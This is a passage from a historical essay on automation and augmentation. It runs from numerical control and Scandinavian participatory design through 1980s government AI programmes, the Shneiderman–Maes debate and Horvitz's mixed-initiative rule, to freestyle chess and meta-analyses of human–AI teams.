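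The evidence about control is weaker, because the engineers explained their decisions some thirty years later. Noble also cited a bitter strike that shut GE's plants in 1946, shortly before Holmes's project began, but it cannot explain why buyers preferred numerical control, since GE had the same labour troubles when it paid for record-playback. GE's managers may have wanted to depend less on machinists whichever method they used. Military requirements and purchases are enough to explain what happened in aircraft factories. Managers' attitudes may help explain why hardly anyone looked for customers elsewhere.

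### The same machines in Massachusetts and Norway

Numerical control did not end managers' dependence on skilled workers, as some had hoped it would. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone had to watch each cut and correct it. Many firms put unskilled people on the machines, saw their error and upgraded the job. Operators also kept some control over the pace of work. Noble found workshops where all the operators had turned the speed dial down to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent.

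By the late 1970s, manufacturers were building small computers into the machines, so an operator could change a program on the spot. Noble compared two plants that used such machines, made similar products and had about the same number of employees. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. At the state weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, all operators learned programming and routinely rewrote the programs they received, and a programmer there told Noble that "the operator knows best".

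This comes close to the comparison of two groups with similar equipment but different roles for workers. The equipment did not determine who controlled it. However, Kongsberg had a powerful union, and Noble thought its arrangement was unusual even for Norway. He believed GE's rules led to worse parts and more idle machines, but he gave no measurements.

Small workshops eventually got numerical control too. In a 1983 survey cited in a letter in The New York Review of Books, plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of all American machine tools and 60 per cent of the numerically controlled ones, so large plants had no more than their share. In 1981 the Japanese company Yamazaki Mazak introduced a control that machinists could program at the machine by answering questions on a screen. About thirty years after GE gave up on record-playback, cheap electronics had made programming by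 machinists a commercial product. The Air Force's choice therefore probably delayed automation that machinists could program themselves, but it did not prevent it.

### UTOPIA

The Kongsberg arrangement grew out of a project that the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started in 1970. The union hired researchers, including Kristen Nygaard, one of the inventors of object-oriented programming, to help its members understand the computer systems their employers were buying. The project led to "data agreements", which required managers to tell unions about new systems early enough for them to comment before decisions took effect. A similar Swedish project, DEMOS, began in 1975. At a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, managers were planning a system that would tell workers when to crawl into position and which bolt to remove. The union investigated the plan, demanded a halt, and got repair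 workers a part in designing an alternative.

Pelle Ehn, who worked on DEMOS, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that unions could bargain over how an employer introduced a system, but the systems on sale left little room for skilled work. He and others therefore decided to help design a new one through the UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to about 1985. The name is an acronym of the Scandinavian words for training, technology and products from a quality-of-work perspective. Computers were taking over typesetting, and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union wanted tools that would still require its members' skills to lay out newspaper pages and prepare pictures.

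About 15 people worked on UTOPIA. Lundin (2005), in *Designing Democracy*, names the Swedish Centre for Working Life as the main funder but gives no total. A tax on employers' wage bills paid for the centre. Sweden's technology development board, two universities and the union made smaller contributions to the project.

The researchers began with interviews and diagrams of how information moved through a newspaper, but the graphic workers could do little with these. The group made progress when it started building mock-ups. *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, describes a wooden mouse, a cardboard laser printer and sequences of slides that stood in for a changing screen. A graphic worker could rehearse laying out a page and notice an awkward step before anyone had written the software. In 1983 the project published a list of requirements that unions could also use when negotiating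 with employers.

Liber, a Swedish state-owned publisher that also supplied computers, was developing a commercial system called TIPS (Text and Image Processing System), which UTOPIA helped to specify. *A New Approach to Text and Image Processing* (Blomberg, Frenckner and colleagues, 1984) describes its "electronic table", which imitated the worktable and lightbox that page makers already used. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried the picture-handling part in daily production, and several other newspapers tested TIPS. Liber then ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company mainly interested in images. Ehn and Richard Badham admit in *Participatory Design and the Collective Designer* (2002) that the technology "never really made it to the market".

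Ehn blames the small Scandinavian countries' lack of money and technical expertise. Even with more money, competition would have been a problem. In 1985 the American company Aldus released PageMaker, which let anyone with a Macintosh lay out a page. PageMaker also helped people do their work, but it served a different group. Journalists and designers who could lay out a page on screen had less need of graphic workers. Ehn had foreseen this conflict and feared that rivalry between the journalists' and graphic workers' unions might do more harm than employers or suppliers. Deciding to build tools that help people still leaves the choice of which people to help, and a tool that helps one group may take jobs from another.

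Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers had kept their occupations far more often in Sweden than in English-speaking countries. Sweden's strong unions and labour laws are a more likely explanation than UTOPIA's list of requirements, though the list may have helped in negotiations. Too few newspapers used TIPS for it to have been the reason.

### A factory system for skilled operators

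The ideas behind ESPRIT 1217, the European project on human-centred manufacturing, came largely from two engineers in Britain. Howard Rosenbrock, a specialist in automatic control at Manchester, believed that engineers should design machines to make use of an operator's skill. Mike Cooley, a trade unionist who had worked at Lucas Aerospace, had written a thesis on how computers affected designers' work, which Murphy (1989) cites in *The ESPRIT Project*, a chapter in a book that Rosenbrock edited. Rauner and colleagues set out the project's theory of "social shaping", in which a technology's development depends on both social purposes and technical possibilities.

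The European Commission supported the project through ESPRIT, its research programme for information technology. CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, does not list the cost. The partners set out to build a complete system for design, machining and scheduling in factories that make small and medium-sized batches. They ran it on networked personal computers on the shop floor and used existing software wherever they could. One new program let people draw a sketch by hand, discuss it and send it to the computer-aided design system.

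The partners tried the system in three places. Rolls-Royce's plant at Leavesden, near London, had a group of automatic lathes with equipment for loading parts. The Selectro factory near Portsmouth used the system to make electrical connectors, and the partners demonstrated the scheduling and sketching programs at the University of Bremen. According to CORDIS, the trials proved the approach flexible and robust, but the record contains no comparison of output or costs with those of an ordinary automated factory. The partners also found that a company installing such a system had to make significant changes to its organisation, training and finances.

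Six of them expected to sell products or services based on the work during 1990. At least one business seems to have followed, since the CORDIS record of a later project lists a firm called Human Centred Systems at the address of BICC, the partner that ran the Selectro trial. There is little sign that the project changed what manufacturers generally bought. Mazak's control was on sale before the project started, so the idea of programming at the machine did not depend on the project.

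### Participatory design after UTOPIA

UTOPIA had much more influence on how people design software. Its approach, in which future users help design a system from an early stage, became known as participatory design. Bødker and colleagues say that early user involvement and cheap prototypes became a standard to which most developers "pay at least lip service". They were describing their own influence, and other researchers were also experimenting with prototypes. But mock-ups did become common practice in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers.

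The methods spread without the unions' political aim, which was to have a say in what employers built and why. A company can invite users to test a cardboard model and still decide alone what to build. Ehn and Badham say that business turned participatory design into "a form of soft technocracy", with user involvement as one more technique for developing software.

Some researchers now want to revive the original aim for AI. *Participatory AI* (2025), by Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, proposes that people affected by an AI system should help design, train and monitor it. The large group behind the paper is mostly at Aarhus University and includes Susanne Bødker of UTOPIA. They give examples from schools, creative work, online knowledge, farming and manufacturing. They mostly leave aside foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other systems run, because some cost more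 than a billion dollars to train and no community could take part on that scale. Their participants can adapt a model to local work but have little say over its basic capabilities. UTOPIA's researchers had started designing their own technology to escape this same position.

Elmqvist and colleagues also review other attempts, citing a study that found most projects brought participants in only after developers had made the main technical decisions. In a more encouraging case, Nekoto and colleagues worked with speakers of more than 30 African languages, many without formal training in machine translation, who helped create the data and tests for new translation systems. Their participation produced something that commercial developers had not supplied.

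### What a prototype needs

GE, UTOPIA and the ESPRIT partners all had systems that worked, at least in trials. Numerical control worked too, though at first it was expensive and its software was unreliable. It survived because the Air Force guaranteed sales, paid people to learn it and made its suppliers use the same programming language. The order for 100 machines mattered more than the development funding, since most machine-tool builders had ignored the technology until then.

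Nobody placed a comparable order for TIPS. Graphic workers helped design it, but newspaper owners decided what to buy and had no obligation to value their employees' skills as the union did. Ehn concluded that unions had to influence the demand for new technology as well as the supply. Kongsberg's union had done this by bargaining over how operators would use machines already on the market, without developing a product of its own.

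TCO, a Swedish union federation for white-collar workers, changed computer equipment by setting environmental standards and certifying the screens that met them. Manufacturers found that the label helped them sell, and by 2000, according to Bødker and colleagues, more than 100 million people were using certified equipment, mostly without knowing that a union was behind it. TCO did not have to build a screen or find capital for a manufacturer. Certifying that a program will preserve a machinist's skill would be harder, because nobody has a test for that as simple as measuring a screen's emissions, which a laboratory can do in an afternoon.

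## Government AI programmes, personal computers and software agents, 1980 to 2010

The US Air Force had sustained numerical control by ordering machines before anyone else wanted them. In the 1980s, governments in Japan, the United States and Europe tried to support AI in much the same way, but missed most of their targets. Personal computers, meanwhile, spread through ordinary sales. They made computing cheap, which ruined the companies that built special hardware for AI, and they later became better machines for AI research than any those companies had sold.

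### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan's trade ministry launched a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The project's research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, based the work on the programming language Prolog. A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer searches for an answer. If told that Aiko is Ben's parent, that Ben is Chie's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Chie's grandparent. Harder questions involve many possible chains of rules, so ICOT planned computers whose processors would follow several chains at once.

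ICOT built such computers, but few people outside the project used them, and they never conversed as planned. At the conference that closed the project in 1992, van Emden urged the field to aim at "IA rather than AI", meaning intelligence augmentation. He recalls in *IA or AI?* that he was living on AI research money himself at the time. He describes AI as a "broad church" that tolerated people who mainly wanted to explore programming languages, so not every grant for AI paid for work on autonomous machines.

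The project had more influence abroad. *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009) describes a swift reaction to what looked like another Japanese industrial threat. American companies formed the research consortium MCC in 1982. Britain's Alvey programme and the European ESPRIT programme began in 1984 and together spent more than $200 million a year on AI. ESPRIT also funded the factory system for skilled operators.

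### What Strategic Computing delivered

The largest American response was the Strategic Computing programme, which ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, announced in 1983. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years and promised one system to each of three armed services.

| Promised system | What it was for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (Army) | Driving itself across country | Completed about three-quarters of its test runs, at up to 5 km an hour |
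| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | Advising a fighter pilot and helping to carry out the pilot's plans | Prototypes that never reached squadrons |
| Battle management system (Navy) | Helping commanders to follow and plan a battle | No finished system by the end of the 1980s, according to Grudin |

Only the vehicle was supposed to do without a person. The other two were aids, so the programme's results say something about both aims.

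Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) give the fullest account of the vehicle in *DARPA's Impact on AI*. They all worked on DARPA programmes and write as admirers, but they are frank about the failures. The vehicle had eight wheels, a colour television camera and a laser scanner. A person typed in a route and held a switch that would stop the vehicle. In August 1987 it made its first cross-country run guided by its own sensors. The chassis could manage 29 km an hour on rough ground, but the computers could not process the images quickly and accurately enough for the vehicle to drive that fast. DARPA ended the funding in 1988.

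When DARPA offered a prize for a driverless desert race in 2004, no vehicle got further than nine miles. A year later, five finished a 132-mile course. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won, gave much of the credit to machine learning and later started Google's self-driving car project.

The Pilot's Associate failed for similar reasons, although it left the pilot in charge. Lockheed's version combined five expert systems, programs that apply if–then rules collected from specialists. They exchanged data correctly, but each followed its own strategy, so the pilot received conflicting advice. The engineers fixed this by giving the systems a shared map of plans and goals, including what the pilot seemed to be trying to do. But they had no general method for reasoning about geometry, so the software could not reliably recognise an enemy's manoeuvre and work out where it would leave the two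 aircraft. An adviser needs to understand a dogfight nearly as well as a machine that flies alone, so building an aid for the pilot instead of an autonomous aircraft did not avoid this problem.

The programme contributed to a steep rise in federal spending on AI research, which the National Academies record in millions of dollars.

| | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 116 | 115 |
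| All other federal AI research | 57 | 136 | 159 |
| Total | 106 | 252 | 274 |

Strategic Computing accounts for about two-fifths of the increase. Applied research grew from 58 to 69 per cent of the total, and industry received about 60 per cent of the programme's money, much of it through established defence contractors. These figures cover only AI, but the programme also paid for new chips and for computers with many processors, which probably explains why Grudin gives a much higher figure for the programme in 1988.

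Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, found that even the programme's veterans disagreed about its goals and achievements. DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its support, because a new office director thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and critics would exploit an unfavourable one. The programme failed when judged by the three systems it had promised. It did better in speech recognition, where DARPA agreed the tests with researchers in advance and so avoided the arguments of the 1970s. Everyone could see each year which methods worked, and most groups quickly adopted them. The programme was best known for its robot vehicle, but its money also helped Dragon Systems, which won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, to produce a dictation program.

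### How cheap computers ended the market for Lisp machines

Many AI researchers of the early 1980s used Lisp machines, computers designed to run McCarthy's programming language. An item in a Lisp program may be a number, a word or a list, and often this is determined only when the program runs. An ordinary computer needed extra instructions to check the item's type. A Lisp machine stored a type label with every item, and its circuits checked the label while they did the calculation. The machines were very expensive, but each gave one programmer a large screen, windows and a mouse. People trying to build autonomous AI therefore had some of the best personal computers of the time.

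Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., were selling Lisp machines by 1982, and Strategic Computing attracted further investment in the business. Then general-purpose workstations, especially those of Sun Microsystems, took the market. Sun sold to many more kinds of customer and used processors that chip makers sold in large numbers, so there was more money to improve the hardware.

An example with invented numbers shows how fast such an advantage can disappear. Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp five times as fast as a workstation and costs four times as much. The workstation doubles in speed every 18 months, and the Lisp machine, with fewer sales to pay for new designs, every three years. After t years the Lisp machine's lead is

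5 × 2^(−t/3)

This reaches 1 after about seven years. But measured by speed per dollar, the lead starts at only 5/4 and disappears in about one year. Grudin writes that by the late 1980s the machines had no significant advantage over Lisp running on cheaper computers such as the Macintosh.

Expert systems stayed in use after the hardware had gone, although a small change in knowledge or working practice could make their rules useless. The National Academies cite an estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were still in use in the late 1990s, when companies were also building small ones into other software. Some users preferred the less ambitious name "knowledge-based systems". Phillips (1999) titled a study of the decade's AI companies *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

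No government programme like Strategic Computing backed personal computers, although they drew on publicly funded research from the 1960s. One of their first great successes was the spreadsheet, which went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. A manager could change one price and see every total that depended on it update, the kind of quick trial Licklider had wanted computers to allow. In 1984 about 8 per cent of American households had a computer, and by 2000 about half did.

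Van Emden was disappointed that people used all this power for Microsoft Office. He argues that writing and printing became tools for thought mainly because of the editors, libraries and notations that grew up around them over centuries, and that Engelbart and Alan Kay did not appreciate this. That is unfair to Engelbart, who had insisted since 1962 on developing methods and training along with machines. Engelbart did, however, expect results too soon.

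Cheap personal computers, which people bought for their own use, eventually helped autonomous AI a great deal as well. The market for video games paid for the development of powerful graphics chips, and by 2009 researchers were using them to train neural networks.

### Grudin's seesaw

Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher who had often worked in AI groups, proposes that HCI and AI competed for money and talent. In his account, HCI languished when AI was in favour and thrived during the slumps known as AI winters. If he is right, governments that funded autonomous AI also slowed work on tools to augment people.

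His best evidence comes from inside organisations. MCC rejected some HCI proposals because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity. It hired many HCI researchers, including Grudin, to work on Lisp projects, some of which were in AI. One of HCI's main journals also turned towards AI in the second half of the 1980s.

The dates fit less well with the idea that HCI grew when AI declined. Influential HCI laboratories did form at PARC, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, which Grudin counts as an AI winter. Attendance at the conference of the main American AI society, the AAAI, peaked at 4,000 to 5,000 in 1986–88 and fell below 2,000 in 1991. Computer science departments then hired more HCI staff in the 1990s. But HCI researchers founded their own society, SIGCHI, in 1982, and the Macintosh brought many computer scientists into the field around 1985,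 in the middle of an AI boom.

*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s and that the number of researchers grew steadily. On that view, the HCI laboratories opened while AI was also growing. SRI's robot group and Engelbart's laboratory both lost ARPA's support in that decade, so ARPA's budget does not show one field gaining at the other's expense either.

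Grudin also reports an episode that contradicts his thesis, in which a slump in AI took money away from HCI at the National Science Foundation. When DARPA cut its AI spending around 1990, researchers looked for other sponsors, and the foundation redirected much of its Human Interaction budget to AI topics.

Falling hardware prices could have produced most of the pattern without any competition. HCI researchers concentrated on products that were about to reach a mass market. Cheap computers created millions of users who had no employer to train them, so companies needed people who could design for beginners. Cheap computers also destroyed the Lisp machine business. HCI could therefore have grown while AI shrank even if no grant had moved between them. In a later history, *A Moving Target*, Grudin (2012) writes that the course of research cannot be separated from hardware, and warns that accounts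 by participants offer "rich insights and questionable objectivity". Competition mattered at MCC, but prices better explain the growth of HCI as a whole.

### Shneiderman against Maes

By the late 1990s the two aims were competing in ordinary software. Some researchers wanted to build agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and take actions on their own. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the idea at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

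Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, act in small reversible steps and see the effect within a tenth of a second. He showed a program that plotted 1,500 films as dots by date and popularity. Users could move a slider to remove films that were too long, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. A similar chart plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and the number of days they had waited for a decision. Unexpected lines of dots turned out to be groups arrested in drug raids on a single day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate what people notice so quickly.

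Maes replied that a chart suits a professional with well-organised data. The World Wide Web, however, was disorganised and always changing, and many of its users had little training. They also had more to keep track of than they could manage, so they would have to delegate. Her group's agents included Letizia, which read ahead through the links on a web page and recommended those that matched the user's interests. Another system let students tell an agent to sell a used CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. Maes said she did not mind losing some control over the details, just as she would not want to repair her own car, however good the tools.

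Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He argued that people who cannot predict what a system will do cannot take responsibility for the result, and that in an emergency they tend to switch it off, as operators had done in cockpits and nuclear control rooms. Maes avoided this problem by choosing tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting a web page.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer together and disagreed mostly about how often software would guess wrong and how serious the consequences would be. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to understand and overrule them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive methods that worked out of sight as long as the visible controls stayed predictable. Web search and online shops later combined the two approaches in roughly this way. Neither presented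 an experiment comparing the approaches on the same task, though Shneiderman urged more testing with real users.

### Horvitz's rule for acting unasked

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research turned those two quantities into a rule. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a program that read incoming email and could open the user's calendar and fill in an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help, based on training with about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

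The program either acts or waits, and the user either wants the help or does not. Each of the four outcomes has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. Horvitz gave no worked numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Program opens it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Program waits | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Waiting when the user wants help still scores 0.6, because the user can open the calendar by hand. The average result of each choice, weighted by probability, is

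act = 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p)

wait = 0.6p + 1.0(1 − p)

The program should act when the first is larger. Collecting the terms gives 0.4p > 0.8(1 − p). On the left is the benefit of helping someone who wants help, B = 1.0 − 0.6, and on the right the cost of bothering someone who does not, C = 1.0 − 0.2. As long as both are positive, the general rule is to act when

p > C / (B + C)

Here the threshold is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 67 per cent. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted window would be worth 0 instead of 0.2, C rises to 1.0 and the threshold to 71 per cent. On a large screen, an unwanted window that covers nothing important might be worth 0.6, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

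Horvitz added the option of asking the user first. Answering a question takes a little time if the user wants help, and is less irritating than an unwanted window if they don't. If asking is worth 0.9 when the user wants help and 0.7 otherwise, the three choices compare as follows.

| Probability that the user wants help | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.44 | Wait |
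| 60% | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.68 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Act |

With these numbers, the program should wait below 50 per cent, ask between 50 and 83 per cent, and act above 83 per cent. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. It also learned how long people spent reading messages of different lengths before they turned to the calendar, so it would not interrupt too early. If it could not find a date in a message, it opened the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

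Horvitz had already worked on Lumiere, a Microsoft project that estimated what help a person needed and whether an interruption would be welcome. Lumiere formed the basis of the assistant in Office 97, which many people remember as an animated paper clip that interrupted too often. In terms of the rule, the assistant's threshold for interrupting someone writing a letter was too low.

The rule settles part of the 1997 debate, because it favours direct manipulation when the software is unsure and an agent when it is confident. It addresses Shneiderman's worry about responsibility less well. A user may lose a skill or stop checking, and the rule doesn't account for this unless somebody includes it in the utilities. The rule also gives the person no permanent role. As a program improves, it makes fewer estimates near 60 per cent and more near 0 or 100, so it asks less and acts alone more often,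 even if the user's preferences stay the same.

### Where the two aims merged

Terry Winograd kept his interest in language when he moved from AI to HCI. His 1970 MIT thesis described a program that followed typed English instructions to move blocks in a simulated world, and it made him one of the best-known young researchers in AI. In 1977 he and several colleagues, some of whom later worked in HCI, published a study of a program that held conversations with people. Grudin thinks the study may have added to doubts about AI because it showed how far such programs were from ordinary conversation.

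By 1986 Winograd had concluded that people understand one another through shared experience that nobody can fully write down as rules. In a book that year, he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, argued for designing computers as tools for human communication. Winograd later taught human-computer interaction at Stanford, where he supervised Larry Page, a founder of Google. Google's search engine ranked pages partly by counting the links people had made between them. Links, which Bush and Engelbart had wanted to help readers follow a line of thought, had also become useful data for an automatic system.

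Winograd came to see less difference between AI and HCI than his own career suggests. According to *Introduction to this special issue on unifying human computer interaction* (De Choudhury, Lee and colleagues, 2020), he contrasted AI's rationalistic approach with HCI's emphasis on design in a 2006 essay, but concluded that both fields tried to impose the metaphor of the computer on all of reality.

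DARPA's own projects also moved between building autonomous machines and augmenting people. In the late 1990s, its Command Post of the Future project set out to give military commanders a system that could plan, reason and understand speech. The developers tried successive prototypes with experienced officers, who kept the shared maps and displays as planning tools and did without most of the AI. Users could drag items from one another's screens into their own. The Army adopted the system, and Brachman and colleagues say that it realised Engelbart's vision in many ways.

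In 2003 DARPA tried again with a programme for office assistants that would learn from their users. SRI, which had once housed both Engelbart's laboratory and Shakey, led the largest project, CALO (Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organizes), with more than 400 researchers. CALO collected the documents its user needed for a meeting, recorded what people agreed to do, and could draft a presentation. To keep their funding, the researchers had to pass annual tests of how much the system improved after a week of learning. CALO's chief architect, Adam Cheyer, used it every day and developed a lighter set of tools from it.

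SRI used those tools to start a company, Siri, whose iPhone app responded to spoken requests. Apple bought the company soon after the app came out in 2010 and built Siri into the iPhone the following year. Siri could do much less than CALO. It did short tasks, such as sending a message or setting a reminder, and usually acted only when asked. Shneiderman had predicted in 1997 that speech would remain useful mainly in special cases, such as when a person's hands were busy, and many of Siri's everyday uses fit that description.

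DARPA's funding of CALO explains why the first successful assistant of this kind came from SRI, and it probably brought the product forward by a few years. Cheyer, who helped to found Siri, goes too far when he writes that Siri and its competitors would not exist without DARPA. Google had offered spoken search on the iPhone since 2008, and other companies had the phones, the speech software and a good reason to combine them.

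## How long a person still adds something to the machine

Under Horvitz's rule, a program acts alone more often as it gets better at judging what its user wants. A whole task can similarly shift to the machine as the machine improves. Putting augmentation first is useful mostly during Licklider's interim, which starts when a machine becomes worth consulting and ends when a person can no longer improve on what the machine would do alone. Chess has passed through nearly all of this period. For other tasks, the evidence comes from several hundred mostly recent experiments on people working with AI.

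### Two comparisons

Researchers can compare a team of person and machine with the person working alone to see whether the machine helps. They can also compare the team with whichever of the two does better alone. If the team does better still, the person and machine show complementarity.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, and sometimes a note on how accurate the AI was with cases of that kind.

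| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Team against person | Team against better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

People sorted the hotel reviews much more accurately with the AI's help, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. With the birds, people and the AI together did better than either did alone.

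Some arithmetic explains how this happens. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. The person corrects a share r of its mistakes and spoils a share s of its right answers. The team's accuracy is then

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

The team beats the AI when the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, which means that

r / s > a / (1 − a)

For an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 2.7. Out of 100 birds, it gets 27 wrong. A person who corrected 20 of those and spoiled 3 of the other 73 would raise the total correct to 90. With the hotel reviews, correcting 8 and spoiling 12 would lower it to 69. These splits are invented, but they produce the totals in the table.

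The threshold rises steeply as the AI improves, so a person whose skill stays the same can go from improving the result to harming it. The threshold is 9 for an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time and 99 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. With the second AI, a person who corrects the one mistake in 100 answers but spoils two right ones makes the team less accurate than the AI alone.

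The comparison with the person alone is much easier to pass, because anyone who copies every answer from a better machine will pass it without contributing anything.

### Chess with computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in May 1997. Kasparov then proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. He played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the same commercial software. The six-game match ended in a 3–3 tie. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. Six games are too few to prove much, but a tie would be expected if the computers caught both players' tactical oversights and so removed one of Kasparov's main advantages.

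"Freestyle" tournaments went further and let people enter with any mixture of players and computers. The best known took place in June 2005 on a server run by ChessBase, a German chess software company. Two entries from Hydra, a chess supercomputer with custom hardware, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four entries left, the company tentatively concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that the most powerful chess player on the planet was "a GM armed with a computer".

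Four days later it had to report a different result. In *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), ChessBase named the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with three computers who had beaten teams of strong grandmasters. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398. Chess ratings predict results with the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Against a typical grandmaster rated 2500, D is 815 for Cramton, and the expected score is just under 1 per cent. Without computers, he could have expected about one point from 110 games.

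In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov attributed the upset to the amateurs' great skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak player with a computer and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a computer and a worse process.

The result is good evidence that people and machines complemented each other in 2005, since powerful machines competed on their own and lost. It is weaker evidence of a lasting human role, because a knockout stage has few games and software could in principle learn to compare several programs' assessments, which was part of the amateurs' method. An entry using Hydra won the next tournament in the series. Human skill still mattered for a time, though, since a Danish mathematician rated 2163, well below grandmaster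 level, won the fifth event as the only person on his team.

By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others struggled to see much advantage in adding a person to a chess engine (a program that chooses moves). In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine came first and the best team with a human member came third. Kasparov still maintained that year that a suitable operator could help a machine beat the best engine. One tournament cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that people stopped adding much in freestyle chess somewhere between 10 and 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. The period of useful teamwork therefore outlasted the contest between champion and machine. Kasparov's later book calls that contest "a tiny dot on the historical timeline" in a passage quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*.

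Human help is most likely to have survived in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argues that people and engines research openings together, although the article also praises a database of correspondence games that the company sells. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* gives examples from a player's own games. In one, against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, the player's 12th move was new, inspired by a human idea and prepared well before the game began.

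Such a move shows that a person can still choose where an engine should look, but the engine might have found it alone with the same weeks of computing time. Results are also weak evidence of what people add, because most games between leading correspondence players now end in draws. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a real human contribution would seldom change the score.

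### Experiments outside chess

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two as a team. These provided 370 comparisons. To combine results as different as diagnostic accuracy and writing quality, they used a standard measure called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. If teams average 76 points, people alone average 70 and the spread is 10, g is about 0.6.

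On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The teams beat both when people were better than the AI, with a g of 0.46, but fell short of the AI when it was better, with a g of −0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which in the formula means a higher r and a lower s.

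The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the team scored 0.27 lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the team scored 0.19 higher. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit teams because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. Only three experiments had divided the task between the person and the AI in advance.

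These averages may hide a trend. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the loss disappears when the analysis covers only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the AI in the 2024 review also classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. Newer systems might therefore have made better partners.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated their earlier review in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents they built to find papers, read them, extract the numbers and update the averages with little human involvement. The update covers only experiments with generative AI, hardly any of which were in the first review.

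| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of team and person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average result, team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Comparisons that also measured the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Average result, team against better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average team outscored about 70 per cent of people working alone. The update shows that generative AI has not removed the loss, but it does not show that teams have become worse, because the change from −0.23 to −0.35 is well within the margin of error. A few unusual experiments made the loss look larger, but without them it was still 0.20.

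The update also revises some earlier findings. Teams that divided the work between person and AI did better on both comparisons, whereas the 2024 review had found no clear effect. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. Neither finding establishes a cause, because the experiments may have differed in other ways.

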